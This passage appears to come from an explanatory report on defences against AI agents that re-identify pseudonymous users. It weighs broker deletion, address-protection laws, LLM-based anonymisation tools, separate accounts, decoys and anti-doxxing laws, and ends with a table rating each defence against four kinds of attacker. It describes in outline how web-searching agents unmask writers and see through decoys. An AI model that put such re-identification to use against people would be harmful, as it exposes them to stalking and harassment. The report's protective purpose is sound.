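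Both studies counted deleted records but did not measure what an attacker could still find. Researchers could run the same agent on volunteers before and after removal, with a control group that deletes nothing, and compare the cost of identifying them. They should also count how often the agent names the wrong person, because removing the right person's records may leave a stranger as the best match.

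### Address-protection laws

Some US states give judges and police officers stronger privacy protection than they give other people. The best-known example is New Jersey's Daniel's Law, named after a judge's son whom a gunman killed at the family's home in 2020. The law lets these officials demand that a business stop disclosing their home address or phone number, and sue if it doesn't comply.

New Jersey's Daniel's Law may not last, because the First Amendment may protect publishing a true address. The state's Supreme Court ruled that officials seeking damages under the law don't have to prove anything about the publisher's state of mind. Experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* think this reading will probably lead the federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, to strike the law down. Dozens of suits against data brokers continue while that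 court considers the question, according to Law360's *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight*. Law360's *4th Circuit Says W.Va. Daniel's Law Is Unconstitutional* reports that the Fourth Circuit has already held West Virginia's version unconstitutional.

Even if these laws survive, they cover few of the people who write under pseudonyms. They also protect addresses, which helps officials whose names are already public but doesn't stop anyone from working out who runs an anonymous account.

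### Rewriting text to remove clues

Deleting names from a text leaves most of the clues in place, which is why the agent could still identify most of the Hacker News users.

Staab and colleagues proposed a more thorough method, adversarial anonymisation, in 2024. As *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes it, one model infers personal facts from a text, a second rewrites the text to prevent those inferences, and the process repeats. If someone writes that they missed the last ferry after a night on the children's ward, the first model might infer that the writer is a nurse on an island. The second might change the sentence to "I finished work late and missed my ride home". This reveals less, but it also removes the details the writer would need to get advice about hospital shifts.

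Users may not want to send a private draft to an AI company for anonymising, but anonymising it with a small local model can destroy much of its meaning. *Look Twice before You Leap* attributes this to greedy rewriting, which keeps removing detail even when the gain in privacy no longer justifies the loss. *AgentStealth* (2025) tries to limit the damage by comparing the text with the original after every round of rewriting. If similarity has dropped by more than a set amount since the previous round, the next prompt includes a warning to preserve the meaning. The comparison uses standard measures of shared words and phrases, which are a rough guide because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a rewrite may still contain a word that identifies the author.

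Local models have since improved. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) automatically searches for better instructions for each kind of text, and with these instructions medium-sized models get results comparable to those of commercial models. It also argues that no single strategy suits every use, because a medical researcher and a forum user need to keep different details.

Li and Li (2026) ran the most relevant test in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, using agents with web search to attack real interview transcripts. Many earlier tests used models that could only guess from the text. Their anonymization system, AURA, masks the passages most likely to identify someone and then fills the gaps with new wording. It produces several versions and chooses between them based on how well they resist an attack and how much useful information they keep.

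All three attacking models identified fewer people when text was anonymised with AURA than with any rival method, excluding methods that add random changes to obtain a formal privacy guarantee. AURA also kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful content than the earlier LLM method, at similar privacy. But the lowest counts came from a version that adjusted how much text to rewrite, while the 6.4-point gain came from a comparison in which both methods rewrote the same amount. Users can't assume that one setting will provide both benefits.

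Another approach replaces real details with invented ones, so that readers can't tell what was removed. *SurrogateShield* (2026) tested this on 100 chatbot queries. An attacking model recovered none of the original details behind the substitutes and 1.53% of those behind visible placeholders. If the queries contained a few hundred details, 1.53% is only a handful, so the difference could be due to chance. The attacker was also trying to recover the original details, which is a different task from searching the web for the person who wrote the queries. On a public forum, an invented age or diagnosis could lead other users to give the wrong advice.

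A tool that checks each post separately may miss clues that accumulate across posts. If every rewritten post has a 1% chance of revealing something important, someone who writes 300 posts has only a 5% chance of revealing nothing important. The tool should therefore read the account's whole history before it approves a new post. The rewritten posts also have to withstand later models, because an attacker in 2028 can search text that seemed safe in 2026.

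In the earlier invented example, an agent named 30% of people correctly and 10% wrongly, and K was about $37. If rewriting cut the correct names to 10% and left the wrong ones unchanged, K would rise only to $70. Someone with a single target would still be two thirds less likely to succeed, and half of the names returned would be wrong.

### Separate accounts, fewer details and decoys

Users can get some of the same protection without software by keeping a separate account for each subject. The film experiment suggests that this helps if the accounts have little in common, since recall was lowest for people with one shared film. Recall was far higher for the Reddit histories split by time, whose halves could cover the same subjects. Someone who replaces an old account with a new one but discusses the same job and hobbies therefore gains much less. A new account also lacks the reputation the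 user built under the old name.

Users can also give vaguer details. Golle's estimates imply that someone who gives only a year of birth instead of a full date is far less likely to be unique. "In my forties" reveals even less and is usually enough for a forum. But it is hard to remember to be vague for years, without knowing which facts an attacker will combine.

Users could also plant false details, or decoys. Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer. According to 爱范儿, the decoys were thanks to an imaginary girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, a false birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer was practising mild, deliberate obfuscation. Only the imaginary girlfriend had any effect, using up about 5% of the agent's budget. For an attempt that costs $3, that is 15 cents, which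 would raise K by 50 cents in the example.

One case proves very little, because even decoys that worked 19 times out of 20 would sometimes fail. The agent also had the volunteer's name from the start and could compare the decoys with true information the volunteer already had online. False details might work better on a pseudonymous account that has never contained true ones. To find out, researchers could add decoys to a random half of 100 volunteers' accounts and compare correct names, wrong names and spending between the two halves. They would need to make sure the decoys didn't describe a real person, because an agent that relied on a false home town and job might name whoever fits them.

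Nobody can control everything that others reveal about them. If ten relatives and friends each have an independent one-in-ten chance of posting a fact that someone wants to hide, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will. Deleting a post also doesn't delete copies of it. Copies of AOL's search logs still exist after twenty years, even if the people in them have since become more careful.

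### Laws against doxxing

Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. Most anti-doxxing laws punish publication rather than investigation, usually when the publisher intends to frighten or harm someone or acts in a menacing way. The Netherlands made doxxing a crime in January 2024, and Australia followed that December. Illinois has let victims sue since January 2024.

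Such a law could in principle deter more attackers than any technical defence discussed here. If one doxxer in a hundred had to pay $10,000, the expected penalty would be $100 per victim, well above the $37 in the example. Little is known about how often police or courts catch doxxers, so the true expected penalty could be close to zero. Some attackers are beyond the law's reach, such as the Russians who doxxed Ukrainian soldiers' families. Others, such as the pupil who doxxed one of the Chinese survivors, may never think about the penalty.

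Requiring proof of intent makes a law easier to defend as a limit on speech, but harder to enforce. The requirement may also exempt members of a crowd who name an innocent person because they honestly believe they have found a criminal. The law applies only after publication, and a victim can't wait months for a court when harassment begins within hours. Someone who learns a name and uses it privately for stalking or blackmail may break other laws, but not one against publishing it.

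No one has tested these defences experimentally against all four attacker profiles. In the table, M marks ratings based at least partly on measurement, and A marks ratings based on argument alone.

| Defence | Lone novice | Crowd | Hired professional | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on bulk collection | Weak from account to name, useful from name to account (A) | Weak: members can share the work (A) | Weak: few accounts to read (A) | Moderate: has to pay for more logins (A) |
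| Expiring old posts | Useful: often arrives late (A) | Moderate: someone may have screenshots (A) | Moderate: may find old copies (A) | Weak: can copy posts as they appear (A) |
| Broker deletion and removal services | Moderate: some profiles survive (M) | Weak: one member has to find one surviving profile (M) | Weak: has paid databases (A) | Weak: has its own records (A) |
| Address-protection laws | Moderate, for officials only (A) | Weak: neighbours may know the address (A) | Weak: can visit or ask around (A) | Weak: has its own records (A) |
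| Rewriting text | Useful: agents identify fewer people (M) | Moderate: a friend may recognise the story (A) | Moderate: can interview people (A) | Moderate: can try again with newer models (A) |
| Separate accounts | Useful if subjects don't overlap (A) | Moderate: a friend may know both accounts (A) | Moderate: has time to compare them (A) | Useful with little overlap, weak with a lot (M) |
| Fewer details | Useful, unless they know the target (M) | Weak: acquaintances add details (A) | Moderate: can look for other sources (A) | Useful: automated matching finds fewer people (M) |
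| Decoys | Weak in the only test (M, one case) | Unclear: may accuse a bystander (A) | Unclear: likely to check facts (A) | Probably weak: checks cost little (A) |
| Anti-doxxing laws | Useful if they fear the police (A) | Weak: blame is spread out (A) | Useful: has a business to lose (A) | Weak against states, moderate against companies (A) |
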